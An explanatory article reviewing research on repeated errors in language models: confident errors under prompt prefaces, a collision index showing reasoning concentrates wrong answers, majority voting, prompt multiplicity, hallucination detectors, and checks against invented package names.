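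The overlap in errors between the prefaces is better evidence. For the chat version of Mistral-7B on one set of questions, 36% of the confident errors that occurred with either preface occurred with both. Random groups of errors of the same size would have overlapped by 8%. The Alice and Bob preface may have encouraged mistakes by describing Alice as the smarter student and having Bob answer the questions, but the child's preface did not.

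A user who repeated the question with one of these prefaces could get the same wrong answer each time, while the plain question would produce the right one. Of the three detection methods tested, measuring the variety of sampled answers missed the most errors. In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put the share of such confident errors at 9% to 43%. They also found that adjusting the models' hidden states corrected up to 22% of errors on questions the models could otherwise answer, but less than 8% on questions they couldn't. This supports the view that the models contained the correct answers to the questions they could otherwise answer.

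### What reasoning does to repeated errors

Reasoning makes models more accurate, but it could also make their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. Each comparison therefore used the same weights, which avoided the differences in training that usually separate a reasoning model from an ordinary one. Four other models, two with reasoning and two without, provided a broader check. Each set-up answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times at temperature 0.6, giving 74,944 answers in total.

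#### The collision index

The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from those a model gave, are identical. For a problem with n wrong answers, of which n_a give the particular answer a, it is:

`C = sum_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))`

Suppose a model answers a problem wrongly six times, giving 12 four times and 15 twice. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six answers were 12, and 0 if all six were different. Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong answers.

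| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. If reasoning made no difference, ten rises out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 tries. This probability overstates the evidence somewhat, because the comparisons involve only two models and the same five benchmarks. Many of the individual differences are also uncertain, and four of the ten 95% intervals include zero.

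The index might have risen only because the model misses fewer problems with reasoning on, and those it still misses could be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems, but the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12.

Reasoning also reduced the number of distinct answers Qwen3-8B gave on MATH-500, from 522 to 339. This count is weaker evidence than the index, because a model that makes fewer errors will give fewer distinct answers even if its errors are just as varied. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the model used the same set of options in both modes, but with reasoning on, it more often repeated the same wrong option.

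#### Why majority voting did not become measurably worse

Majority voting means asking a model the same question several times and using the most common answer. It works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. If three of eight answers are correct, the correct answer wins when the other five are all different but loses when they are identical.

The results on MATH-500 don't clearly confirm this. Voting over eight answers raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the four set-ups with reasoning and 3.5 points for the four without, but the reasoning set-ups already scored about 95%, so they had much less room to improve. Voting cut the error rate by about 25% in both groups.

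Reasoning made voting less able to find the correct answer on difficult problems, but it also made those problems less common. In the same-weights comparisons, it reduced the average share of problems where fewer than half of the answers were correct from 36.9% to 13.6%. How the errors are spread matters mainly on these problems, because the correct answer nearly always wins the vote on the others.

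Althoubi also separately analyzed the problems for which some, but fewer than half, of the answers were correct. Voting found the right answer to 9.8% of these with reasoning and 14.4% without. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.10), since there were few such problems with the reasoning models. Concentrated errors may therefore still harm voting, but any harm was too small for this experiment to detect.

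Giving more weight to confident answers did not help either. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on every combination of set-up and benchmark. In these 280 tests, no method was significantly better than a simple majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted and simple votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

When checking an answer by asking again, the lower error rate with reasoning may matter more than the greater similarity of the errors. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B was right 84.4% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. If the model always got a given problem right or always got it wrong, two matching answers would be wrong 6.5% of the time without reasoning and 2.7% with it. But on a problem the model can't solve, its answers are more likely to match with reasoning on, so asking again is less likely to reveal the error.

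### Changing the prompt to separate unstable and persistent errors

Repeating one prompt can't show whether an answer depends on how the prompt is arranged. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested for this dependence in 16 older open models on eight benchmarks. They shuffled the answer options or the worked examples, or paraphrased the text. They took the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as each model's answer, so random sampling could not have caused the changes in answers.

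Prompt multiplicity occurs when prompts with similar overall accuracy produce different answers to individual questions. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 34.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.6%, and neither score varied much between prompts. But the first model changed its answer at least once on 60.5% of the questions, and the second on only 31.0%.

Ganesh and colleagues call an answer persistent if two randomly chosen prompts have at least an 80% chance of producing the same option. This divides the questions into three groups: persistently right, persistently wrong and unstable. A question can be unstable even if the benchmark's usual prompt produces the right option. Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, as might be expected of a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Med-HALT had many more unstable answers, which suggests that the models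 were often guessing.

The researchers then tested four detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. Average scores differed significantly between persistent and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 detector-benchmark combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, no detector significantly separated right answers from wrong ones. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such detectors measure consistency instead of correctness. This conclusion is a little too strong, since the detectors did separate right from wrong answers in six combinations, and the test compared average scores, not how well a detector classifies individual answers. The conclusion does explain why a detector can work well on guesses and fail on misconceptions.

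### What each pattern of repeats justifies

For a question with one correct answer, repeated queries support different conclusions depending on what changes.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers differ between runs of one prompt | At least one answer is wrong | Whether any of them is right |
| Answers match between runs but change with the wording | The answer depends on the wording | Which wording, if any, gives the right answer |
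| Answers match across runs and wordings | The model has a stable answer | Whether it learned a fact or an error |
| Answers match across several models | The answer is not peculiar to one model | Whether the models share an error |

Disagreement between repeated answers is therefore a good reason to reject an answer or look it up. Agreement can reduce doubt, but it can't replace an outside source when a mistake would be serious, as with a drug dose, a legal citation or a command that installs software. If the answer is already stable, more repeats won't remove the need for that source.

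The outside source also has to show whether a package is safe, not only whether it exists. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that prevents a model from completing any package name missing from an official list. The system reduced invented names to zero in the paper's tests, but the guarantee depends on the list being correct and complete. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, a list copied from the live repository will include it. Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of known good packages more effective, although someone has to keep checking and updating it.

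Giving the model access to documents doesn't fully solve the problem either. Ganesh and colleagues found that searching Wikipedia before answering reduced errors overall, but different wordings of a question sometimes retrieved different documents. Some answers that had been persistently wrong became unstable instead. A person checking an important claim should open the source and read the relevant passage, because a model's answer can be wrong even when the source it cites is real.
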